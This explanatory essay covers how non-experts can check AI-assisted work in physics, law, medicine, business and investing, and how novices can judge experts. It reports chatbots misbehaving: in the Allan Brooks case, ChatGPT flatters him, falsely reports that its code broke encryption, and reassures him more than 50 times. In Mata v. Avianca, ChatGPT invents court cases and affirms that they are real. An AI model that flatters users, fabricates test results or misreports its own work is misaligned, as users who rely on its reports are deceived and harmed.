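These are observers' descriptions, and nobody has measured how common the pattern is. eggsyntax says many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, but gives no figures. For comparison, eggsyntax refers readers to a collection of rejected submissions, which leaves out anyone whose idea was good. A person with a correct theory could also have had a long conversation and received no replies. The list therefore gives people a reason to check their work, but they can't use it to estimate the chance that they are wrong.

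### Allan Brooks and the encryption test

One such case is unusually well documented. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto who hadn't finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Hill and Freedman (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* that the conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks gave them the full transcript of more than 3,000 pages.

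Early on, Brooks said that current methods for modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". With ChatGPT, Brooks developed a theory called Chronoarithmics, in which numbers emerge over time instead of being fixed. Brooks came to believe that the theory could be used to take down the internet and to build a levitation beam and a force-field vest.

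The theory was vague, but one of its supposed uses was easy to test. According to ChatGPT, the theory could break the standard encryption that protects payments worldwide. A friend could have encrypted a sentence with ordinary software, kept the password and sent Brooks the scrambled text. If the method worked, Brooks could have recovered the sentence. A false theory would almost certainly have failed this quick, inexpensive and clear test.

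Brooks did ask for proof. According to Hill and Freedman, ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack the encryption, made little progress, and then falsely reported success. Brooks couldn't tell that it had failed. Terence Tao, who looked at some of the material for the reporters, said that when asked for code to verify something, a language model will often "just cheat".

The result Brooks received therefore did not come from a real test. The same chatbot had helped to invent the theory, then ran the simulation and reported the outcome, so its report was no more independent than its compliments. The report was probably more persuasive, because broken encryption sounds like evidence from outside the conversation.

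Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. It also drafted warnings for him to send to security agencies and experts. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. His best friend came to believe him too, but was also relying on what the chatbot had produced.

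The episode ended when Brooks described the whole project to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. He confronted ChatGPT, which after a long exchange responded that the discovery wasn't real. Hill and Freedman later had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue parts of the original conversation, and both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini seems to have helped him because he had presented the whole story in his first message instead of building it up over weeks.

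Brooks's case is a single extreme one, and he may not be a typical amateur. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, though Brooks's own therapist did not think he had been delusional. Some chatbots have also improved. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test in which a newer ChatGPT model and Claude pushed back on the delusions, while Grok and Gemini encouraged them.

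### A professional's paper with an AI's idea

Brooks had no training, but a professional can also miss an AI's mistake. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper on quantum theory in Physics Letters B. Hsu announced in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper's main idea had come from GPT-5.

Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the state the system is in. Some physicists have proposed nonlinear versions, in which it does. Hsu (2025) asked in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* whether these versions are compatible with relativity.

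Relativity allows many equally good ways to divide spacetime into successive moments. Someone could move the present forward a little at one place, x, and then at a distant place, y, or do it in the opposite order, and both must lead to the same state. GPT-5 proposed using this requirement to test nonlinear theories. In symbols,

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state of the system, and δ/δσ(x) is the rate at which it changes as the present moves forward at x. The square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders.

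In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) argued that this tests the wrong property. He compared three linear theories with their nonlinear counterparts. In a local theory, what happens at a point depends directly only on conditions at that point.

| Type of theory | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |
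| Nonlocal, with influences that take time to travel | Fails | Fails |

The result depends only on whether the theory is local, so making the theory nonlinear doesn't change it. This matters most for the physicist Steven Weinberg's local nonlinear theory, which passes the test even though physicists Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed about 35 years ago that it conflicts with relativity.

Their argument uses entangled particles, whose properties are linked. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one particle from a pair whose spins are always opposite. Before anyone measures them, the average value of Bob's spin is 0. If Alice measures hers and finds it pointing up, the average for Bob's becomes −1. In Weinberg's theory, the rule for Bob's particle depends on that average, so Alice's measurement instantly changes how his particle behaves, however far away he is. GPT-5's criterion doesn't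 account for entanglement, so it cannot detect this effect.

Hsu's paper says that Weinberg's theory passes only on the assumption that operations at distant places don't interfere with each other, and argues that nonlinear evolution undermines this assumption. Oppenheim considers that step unwarranted. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, also rejects Hsu's central claim, but for a different reason. He calculates that the extra term in the equation cancels, so the local nonlinear theory meets the requirement even though it allows signals faster than light. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) treats the claim that nonlinear theories typically fail the test as rebutted.

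In a reply under Oppenheim's essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu pointed to a recent nonlinear model by the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran, who believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument. The model fails the new conditions, so Hsu suggested that these conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also thought the question deserved a closer look because researchers still propose such theories. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, agreed that ruling out this model was a valid unsolved problem. Oppenheim answers that the model fails the conditions because it is nonlocal, and that the older argument applies to it anyway. Hsu's reply doesn't explain how conditions that don't test for nonlinearity could show that nonlinearity is the problem.

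Expertise was not enough to catch the mistake at first. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* explains that Hsu has one AI model propose ideas and another check them. The paper also passed peer review. Oppenheim initially objected only that physicists had answered the question decades ago, and noticed the deeper problem when he looked more closely. When he asked three leading models of late 2025 to review the paper, none found the error until he pointed them towards it.

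But Oppenheim was able to publish his objection within weeks, without any experiment, because Hsu had stated the criterion precisely enough for someone else to apply it to six examples. A theory as vague as Chronoarithmics gives a critic much less to test.

### A composer's result in general relativity

Brandon Yates composes music for an animated series and has no formal training in physics. In January 2026 he watched online lectures by the physicist Eric Poisson. He then wrote a computer algebra program to study what happens when two spacetimes meet at a thin shell, a problem for which general relativity has established rules. By March he had a result he thought might be new. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* reports that the journal's referees asked only for changes in presentation, and the paper appeared in June.

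The next day, a physicist complained to the journal that Yates, given his background, had probably relied heavily on AI. Yates said he had used it only for academic phrasing, typesetting and help with a script that verifies the results. The journal found no evidence of improper use, though it couldn't be certain. Poisson saw no sign of major AI involvement either. He called the work a straightforward exercise without particular interest or novelty, but found nothing objectionable in it.

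Yates is an amateur in physics, but he could check equations quickly with a computer algebra program. The program manipulates equations by exact rules, so it can subtract one side of a proposed equation from the other and show whether anything is left. As with a proof in Lean, someone still has to check that the program tests the right equation, especially since an AI helped prepare the verification script.

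Yates could use this check because he took general relativity as given and asked what follows from it. Hanne was trying to explain something the theory leaves open, and an algebra program can't determine what dark energy is. Yates also couldn't use algebra to judge whether his result was new or interesting. He searched the literature for that, and Poisson judged him too optimistic.

### AI can calculate better than it can choose a theory

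Current AI is extremely good at the kind of work that Yates did with his program. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. Each problem would typically take a world expert in the right area about a day or less. The answers were definite, hard to guess and impossible to look up. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with internet access, at an average cost of less than $3 each, and 46 without it.

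Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first, but when the specialists looked again, they found that the answers were right and their own solutions had subtle errors. So an amateur who needs a well-defined calculation can now get one that is probably as reliable as an expert's.

Other models were less reliable. GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the problems with internet access, partly because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. It and Gemini 3.8 Flash also used five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) found that five models could rederive between 49% and 68% of a set of published results, and that conceptual errors remained even when the models had tools. Faulty marking can distort such scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found serious flaws in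 leading physics tests when experts marked the answers again.

Even a perfect score on TheoPhysEval would provide little evidence about Hanne's theory. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to construct a theory, ask good questions about it and turn those questions into calculations. The test begins after these steps. Most of its problems adapt a specialist's published calculation, so someone had already judged the theory worth using and the question worth asking.

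The only problem that no model solved went in the opposite direction, giving a curve and asking which equation had produced it. That is a little closer to finding a theory that fits the data, but a single problem with slightly tricky wording is little evidence of a general weakness.

Chandra and colleagues add that, in their experience, AI agents are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. They also find that agents asked to suggest new problems tend to dwell on details that people would find uninteresting. Schwartz likewise thinks current models lack taste, a sense of which ideas are likely to lead somewhere. Neither measured this, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

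Better calculation can help or harm an amateur. An agent that can solve these problems could easily show Hanne that light has lost far too little energy. It could also fit her adjustable number to the data and write the chapter on black holes without algebra errors. A physicist skimming the forty pages would then find fewer obvious mistakes, but the one on the first page would remain.

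## Law, medicine, business and investing, where feedback is late or misleading

A physicist could find the mistake on Hanne's first page within minutes, but no physicist has much reason to read it. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and a judge has to deal with whatever the parties file. Patients, shopkeepers and investors see what happens after they follow a chatbot's advice. All of them get more feedback than Hanne gets on dark energy. That feedback is still much less useful than a missing €18, because it tends to come late or depend on many things besides the quality of the advice.

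| Field | Main feedback | When it comes | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Objections from the other side, then the court's decision | Weeks to years | Weak legal theories and good arguments left out |
| Medicine | Whether the patient gets better | Days to months | Wrong advice about complaints that clear up anyway |
| Business | Sales and profits | Weeks to years | Decisions that cost less than the usual ups and downs |
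| Investing | Share prices | Seconds | Bad choices that happen to make money |

### More people are going to court without a lawyer

For decades, about 11% of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. It grew most in cases where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes. It hardly changed in patent and securities fraud cases, which need specialist knowledge throughout. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found a similar pattern. In appeals over social security benefits, where affordable representatives are easy to find, the share of plaintiffs without one fell from 6.4% to 4.0%.

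This is roughly what one would expect if chatbots had made complaints easier to write. But Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data can't prove that AI is driving the increase, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown causation. They also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote some of these complaints, so the test shows that AI is in use, but not who would have stayed out of court without it.

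Self-represented cases have turned out much the same since ChatGPT appeared. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before its release and 63% afterwards. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined individual complaints by people without lawyers. It scored each complaint for features typical of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length and frequent use of certain words, and compared high-scoring complaints with the rest.

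| | Looks AI-written | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff had not appeared in the sample before | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The AI-like complaints cited more law, which used to suggest that the author had done some research, but courts dismissed them more often. The difference in wins could easily be chance, since 6.4% is three cases out of 47. The dismissals don't show that AI made anyone's complaint worse, because chatbots may have made people with weaker cases more likely to sue, and many cases from this period haven't finished. The score is also only a rough guide to who used AI, as some complaints from before ChatGPT score just as high.

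### Invented cases are easy to expose

American courts rely heavily on earlier decisions, so a legal argument usually cites several. A citation gives the case's name and where to find it, so anyone can look it up. Language models sometimes invent decisions that sound real, an error known as hallucination.

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known example. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had about thirty years' experience, but mostly in state courts. This case was in federal court and depended on an international treaty about air travel, so he was working outside his field. He asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would help his client, and it produced several that did not exist. When he asked whether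 one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was.

His firm filed the argument on 1 March 2023. About two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the decisions it cited. Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed texts that had also come from ChatGPT. Castel remarked that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and in June he imposed a $5,000 penalty.

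Schwartz had asked the chatbot that invented the cases whether they were real, whereas Avianca's lawyers were independent of it and had a reason to look for errors. The day he penalized Mata's lawyers, Castel dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late. Real citations would have spared the lawyers the penalty, but they probably wouldn't have saved the case.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed an October copy and found that 885 of its 1,492 American entries, or 59%, involved people representing themselves, and another 587 involved lawyers.

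These figures don't show that amateurs are more careless than lawyers. About 17% of federal civil cases involve self-represented people, but the database also covers state courts, where they are much more common. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many people used AI without such errors.

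Cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes this mainly to better AI models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. The latest counts may rise as he finds more decisions, but the fall is striking because more people are using AI in court.

The problem also occurs outside the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Law360 Canada counted at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026.

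An amateur can find such errors before an opponent does. Hicks describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that takes a citation and opens the case if it exists. The check is fast and requires no legal training, but it catches only citations to cases that don't exist.

### Why losing a case teaches so little

The same tool would accept a real case that is irrelevant to the argument. According to Hicks, someone has to read the decision to discover that it doesn't support the point. Finding out whether a later court has overturned it usually takes a paid subscription. It takes a lawyer who knows the case to notice that an argument is weak or that a stronger one is missing. Hicks reports that in tests by the legal AI company Harvey, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

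Suppose Hanne's former landlord keeps her deposit, and a chatbot helps her sue him for breaking a housing law. Her complaint cites only real court decisions, but the law doesn't apply to flats like hers. She could have won by relying on her lease. The landlord's lawyer has no reason to point out the better argument, and a judge generally can't act as her lawyer. If she loses, she may wrongly conclude that the landlord was in the right or that the judge was unfair.

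A loss is even less informative when nearly everyone loses. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites research showing that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time in federal district courts between 1998 and 2017. Suppose that such plaintiffs lose 90% of the time with a sound legal theory and 99% of the time with an unsound one. A loss then multiplies the odds that the theory was unsound by

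99 / 90 = 1.1

After waiting months for a clear result, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her theory was unsound should raise that estimate only to 52%.

Judges usually explain their decisions, and an amateur can learn much more from the explanation than from the result. But judges often dismiss a case for reasons unrelated to who was right, for example because the plaintiff chose the wrong court or missed a deadline. The explanation is also in legal language, so an amateur may well ask the chatbot that wrote the complaint to interpret it.

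Courts respond inconsistently to AI errors in briefs. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) describes how three state appeals courts treated people without lawyers who made such errors. One dismissed the action, another ordered the person to pay thousands of dollars in legal fees, and the third gave a warning. The facts of the cases differed, but somebody who gets only a warning could easily think the mistake was minor.

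### A check that nobody runs

Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations because exposing a false one would help their client. Few readers of a scientific paper gain anything by looking up its references, although checking them is just as easy.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match, for instance because of formatting errors, so they measured how often this happened before chatbots became common and counted only the increase since then. They estimate that the four collections they examined gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. They consider this estimate conservative.

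By August 2025, invented references made up 0.21% of the total in a collection of biology papers and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for early versions of papers in law and the social sciences. Most were spread thinly across many papers that otherwise cited real work. They were more common in papers by small teams and by people who had published little. On SSRN, senior authors on affected papers had 73.2% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers.

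Many of these authors have scientific training and wouldn't count as amateurs. But less experienced researchers know fewer of the papers in their field, so they are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. Amateurs would presumably be even less likely to notice.

Moderators, editors and reviewers missed most of the invented references. Moderators at arXiv rejected a disproportionate share of the papers containing them, yet an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from their early versions to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. Editors and reviewers could have found most of them with a quick search.

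Some invented references are now harder to catch because they appear in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. Google Scholar creates entries for works that papers cite, even if it can't find the works themselves, and a growing number of its entries don't match any real publication. Someone who looks up an invented reference may therefore find it listed and conclude that the work exists.

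The data end in 2025, and newer models may invent fewer references. The audit also couldn't detect real papers cited for claims they don't make. Zhao and colleagues believe this is more common than inventing references, and it is much harder to check.

### Chatbots know more medicine than their users get from them

Patients also have to decide what to do with an answer they can't fully judge. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

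The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of these situations. Each had to choose what to do and name the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
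|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

With each of the three models, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% included the right response. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher. People would therefore have done at least as well without the chatbot, even though it could have named a relevant condition almost every time.

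Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 participants left important facts out of their first message to the chatbot. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about these, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. In one extreme case, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got advice from the chatbot to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

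People also dropped correct suggestions when they chose among the chatbot's. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selections were hardly more accurate than the chatbot's list. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Another had a better method, holding back some facts and using them later to test the chatbot's suggestions.

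These data date from August to October 2024, and the models tested are now far behind the best. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, which would solve part of the problem. The participants also read about symptoms instead of feeling them, so they may have left out details that a real patient would mention at once.

Answers can also be wrong even when the question is complete. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed 888 answers from four chatbots to the kinds of questions patients ask. Depending on the chatbot, the doctors found problems in 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers and considered 5% to 13% unsafe. Those models are old too, but patients who received such answers would have needed a doctor to tell them which were unsafe.

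### Why getting better is poor evidence of good advice

The participants never found out what would have happened to them. Real patients do, but the outcome is often misleading because most everyday complaints get better whatever the patient does. People also tend to ask for help when they feel worst, so they will probably improve afterwards even if the advice is useless. If a chatbot recommends honey for a cold, the patient may credit the advice when the cold clears up a week later.

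Bad advice can even look better than good advice. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache, and ten of them have something dangerous. One chatbot tells everyone to rest at home. Another sends nine of the ten to hospital, along with 100 people who don't need to go.

| | Always says to rest | Looks for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless headaches, correctly told to rest | 990 | 890 |
| Harmless headaches, sent to hospital | 0 | 100 |
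| Dangerous headaches, sent to hospital | 0 | 9 |
| Dangerous headaches, told to rest | 10 | 1 |
| Right advice | 99.0% | 89.9% |

The first chatbot is useless, like the program that labelled everyone as low-income, but 99% of its users recover at home and so have good reason to trust it. A hundred users of the second spend an evening in a waiting room unnecessarily. The second chatbot is much safer, but only someone who followed all 1,000 people could see that. Each user sees only her own outcome, and if hers is one of the dangerous cases, she may find out too late to do anything about it.

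Some medical questions can be checked quickly. A thermometer shows whether a child has a fever, and a home pregnancy test gives a result in minutes. These tests work because they measure the condition directly. Recovery is a less direct test of a treatment because it also depends on the illness and the body's ability to heal itself.

### Business advice in Kenya

A business owner sees sales figures every day, but those figures also depend on the weather, the season, competitors and luck. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested AI advice on real businesses in a field experiment, published as *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024).

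In a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, a randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice on WhatsApp. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did just over 15% better with it, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

Shah and Levy mention this experiment as an exception to the many others in which weaker performers gained the most from AI. Customer service agents, for example, often handle problems that colleagues have solved before, so an AI can pass on what the best agents say. But a shop owner in Kenya has to decide which suggestions suit her own customers and street.

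An early version of the paper suggested that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. A later version found no important difference in what the two groups asked or in the advice they got. Their results differed because of which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Bean and colleagues' participants similarly couldn't pick out the good suggestions, which were often on the list. The better owners presumably knew more about how to choose, but the experiment didn't vary that knowledge, so it can't prove this.

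The owners who lost money could hardly have learned it from their own sales. Suppose a shop takes in 100 a week on average, with weekly results typically varying by 20 in either direction. The owner follows some advice that lowers the average to 92. She compares n weeks before the change with n weeks after it. The difference between the two averages has a typical error of

20 × √(2/n)

A common standard is to take a difference seriously when it is twice as large as this error. For the drop of 8 to meet that standard, n has to be 50. She would need a year of sales before the change and another year after it, with nothing else changing in the meantime. A gain of 15 would meet it after about 14 weeks. Otis and colleagues could detect the effects sooner because they compared hundreds of businesses that had an assistant with others that did not.

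A business owner could get quicker feedback by asking narrower questions. If a chatbot suggests a new sign, she can count how many people stop to look at it. But those people might buy nothing, so she still wouldn't know whether the sign was worth the money.

### Investing, where feedback is instant and says little

An investor can get an accurate share price every second, but, as with past results in roulette, she can learn almost nothing from it about what will happen next.

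Suppose Hanne buys shares in five companies in January because her chatbot gave a sensible reason for each, and by December they have risen by 12%. Her profit seems to confirm the reasons. But if the whole market rose by 15%, she would have made more from a fund that holds every share, and her account may not show her that.

Even beating the market is weak evidence. Suppose 1,024 people each follow a different chatbot's tips, and the tips are no better than chance. Each person has a 50% chance of beating the market in any one year. After five years,

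1,024 × (1/2)⁵ = 32

people will have beaten it every single time. Their records are accurate and their confidence is understandable, but they have no more skill than the others. They are also the people most likely to tell their friends about it.

Real skill is just as hard to recognise. Suppose an investor's method earns an average of 2 percentage points a year more than the market, but her results typically vary by 15 points around that average. By the same standard as for the shop, she would need n years of results, where

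2 = 2 × 15 / √n

This gives n = 225 years. If her method earned an extra 5 points a year, which would be extraordinary, it would still take 36 years. Checking the price more often wouldn't help, because only the number of years she has been investing matters here.

Brad Barber and Terrance Odean showed in 2000 that investors can do badly even while watching their results. They studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Barber and Odean attributed much of the trading to overconfidence. The data long predate chatbots, so they can't show whether AI advice makes investors better or worse. A chatbot that talked these households out of trading would have helped them a great deal, but one that justified every trade they suggested would probably have made their results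 worse.

As in the other fields, some mistakes are much easier to find than others. Hanne can check in minutes what a fund charges, whether her five shares are all in the same industry, and whether the chatbot's sums are correct. An extra charge of 1% a year would take about a quarter of her savings over thirty years, since 0.99³⁰ is 0.74. She can work that out before she invests, but she may never find out whether she chose good shares.

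## Experts, referees and a second AI as substitute checks

Hanne may never find out whether she chose good shares, and new observations could take decades to settle what dark energy is. When a mistake takes years to show, an amateur needs a person, an institution or another AI to find it sooner. Each has some of the qualities of a good check.

| | An expert who agrees to look | A journal or archive | A second AI |
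|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to days | Days to months | Minutes |
| Cost | A favour that experts can rarely grant | Little for the author, a lot for the people who read | Almost nothing |
| Clear to an amateur | Usually, if the expert explains | Often just a yes or no | Yes, even when it is wrong |
| Hard to game | Fairly | Less than before AI | No, since the wording of the request can change the answer |
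| Independent | Yes, unless the author chose someone who already agreed | Yes | Partly |
| Coverage | Good for conflicts with established knowledge | Uneven | Better for calculations than for the choice of idea |

### How a novice can choose an expert

Suppose Hanne writes to two physicists and they disagree. She can't settle the question herself, because that would take the knowledge she lacks. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can still have good reasons to trust one expert more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence:

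- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- their credentials, and what people who assess experts think of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can't easily judge experts by their arguments, since she usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman counts as a sign of greater knowledge. He warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression. A chatbot can now produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds, so this sign is probably less reliable than when he wrote in 2001.

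Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can judge today may be one anyone can check later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which few people can assess now but anyone there that day will be able to check by looking up. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that this person knows something she doesn't. She can then extend some trust to the people this expert trains.

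This helps Hanne only partly. Physicists have an excellent record with general relativity, where she went wrong, but none has a record of correctly explaining dark energy.

### Why a thousand supporters can count as one

Agreement among experts seems easy to use, since a novice only has to count. Goldman shows why counting can mislead. Suppose that Anna and Ben both believe a claim. Let A stand for Anna's believing it and B for Ben's. Learning that both believe it multiplies the odds that it is true by

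[P(A | true) / P(A | false)] × [P(B | A and true) / P(B | A and false)]

Suppose Anna believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her belief in a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If Ben is just as accurate, investigates separately and also believes the claim, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, and a novice who began at 50% should be 94% confident. But if Ben repeats whatever Anna says, he will agree with her whether she is right or wrong. His agreement then leaves the odds unchanged, and the novice should stay at the 80% that Anna's opinion alone justifies, however many other people repeat her.

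If Ben is as likely to follow Anna when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement adds no evidence that she is right, even if he follows her only 40% of the time. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. One reason for doubt is that Ben may have chosen Anna as his guide because he is good at recognising experts. In that case, a novice learns something new about Anna from his support.

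### Does the novice need expertise to use the evidence?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, has a more basic objection. He agrees that people use Goldman's kinds of evidence, but thinks they do so mostly to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will be impressed by a professor, while someone who distrusts them will be impressed by a dissident with other credentials, and both will believe they are following the evidence. To tell whether a consensus reflects independent judgement or groupthink, a novice would need to know how scientists in that field normally rely on one another, which only specialists know.

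An expert's track record is also an incomplete check. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the car stops well, you know he can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is also not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

In *Knowledge about skepticism*, a reply to critics, Levy says he doubts only that applying the criteria justifies novices' beliefs in the way Goldman wanted. He doesn't conclude that novices can't learn from experts.

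Two papers offer more hopeful answers. Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated communities whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The communities learned whom to trust without anyone labelling the experts in advance, and learned faster when members shared information about reputations. This requires some way to see who performed better, so it would work much sooner for weather forecasts than for theories of dark energy. Skipper, in *The Humility Heuristic*, proposes that people worth trusting admit what they don't know, so a novice can at least ask advisers about the limits of their knowledge.

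Goldman and Levy write mainly about disputes between experts, but most amateurs have an easier problem. Nearly every cosmologist would reject Hanne's first page for the same reason, so she can ask any of them without deciding who is best, and she can find one on the website of any university physics department. Levy's objection matters if Hanne has already decided that physics departments are closed to new ideas.

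### Cognitive islands

In some fields, finding even one real expert may be hard. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed, and "subtle" if they can't. Axe-throwing is obvious because anyone can tell whether the axe hits the target. He gives particle physics, number theory and abstract painting as likely examples of subtle fields.

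Outsiders can still assess a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. For example, nuclear engineering relies on particle physics, and everyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field a cognitive island if no obvious field depends on it. Only an island's own experts can recognise expertise in it. He thinks morality and aesthetics are plausible islands, but doesn't insist on any particular case and allows that perfect islands may not exist.

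The checks available in a field can also change. Nguyen writes that he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage, but a proof assistant could now do much of that checking for him.

Working technology supports expert judgment on only part of Hanne's theory. Satellite navigation has to correct for general relativity, so the map on her phone gives her a reason to trust people who understand relativity. No working technology depends on a particular explanation of dark energy, so she has no such reason to trust a cosmologist's theory of it.

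### How bad judgement chooses bad advisers

Nguyen worries mainly about people who do seek advice. Someone on a cognitive island has to judge advisers by her own understanding of the field. If that understanding is badly wrong, she will choose advisers who are wrong in the same way, and their support will make her more confident. He calls the result a runaway echo chamber. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor dishonest and checks her views as conscientiously as she can.

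The same thing can happen on the mainland to someone who doesn't know which outside test to use. Suppose Hanne finds an online forum where 200 people discuss dark energy. Of these, 180 know that light loses energy in an expanding universe without passing it on to anything, and 20 share her belief that the energy must go somewhere. Hanne thinks the 180 don't understand the conservation of energy, so she takes her theory to the 20, who all tell her that the first page is sound.

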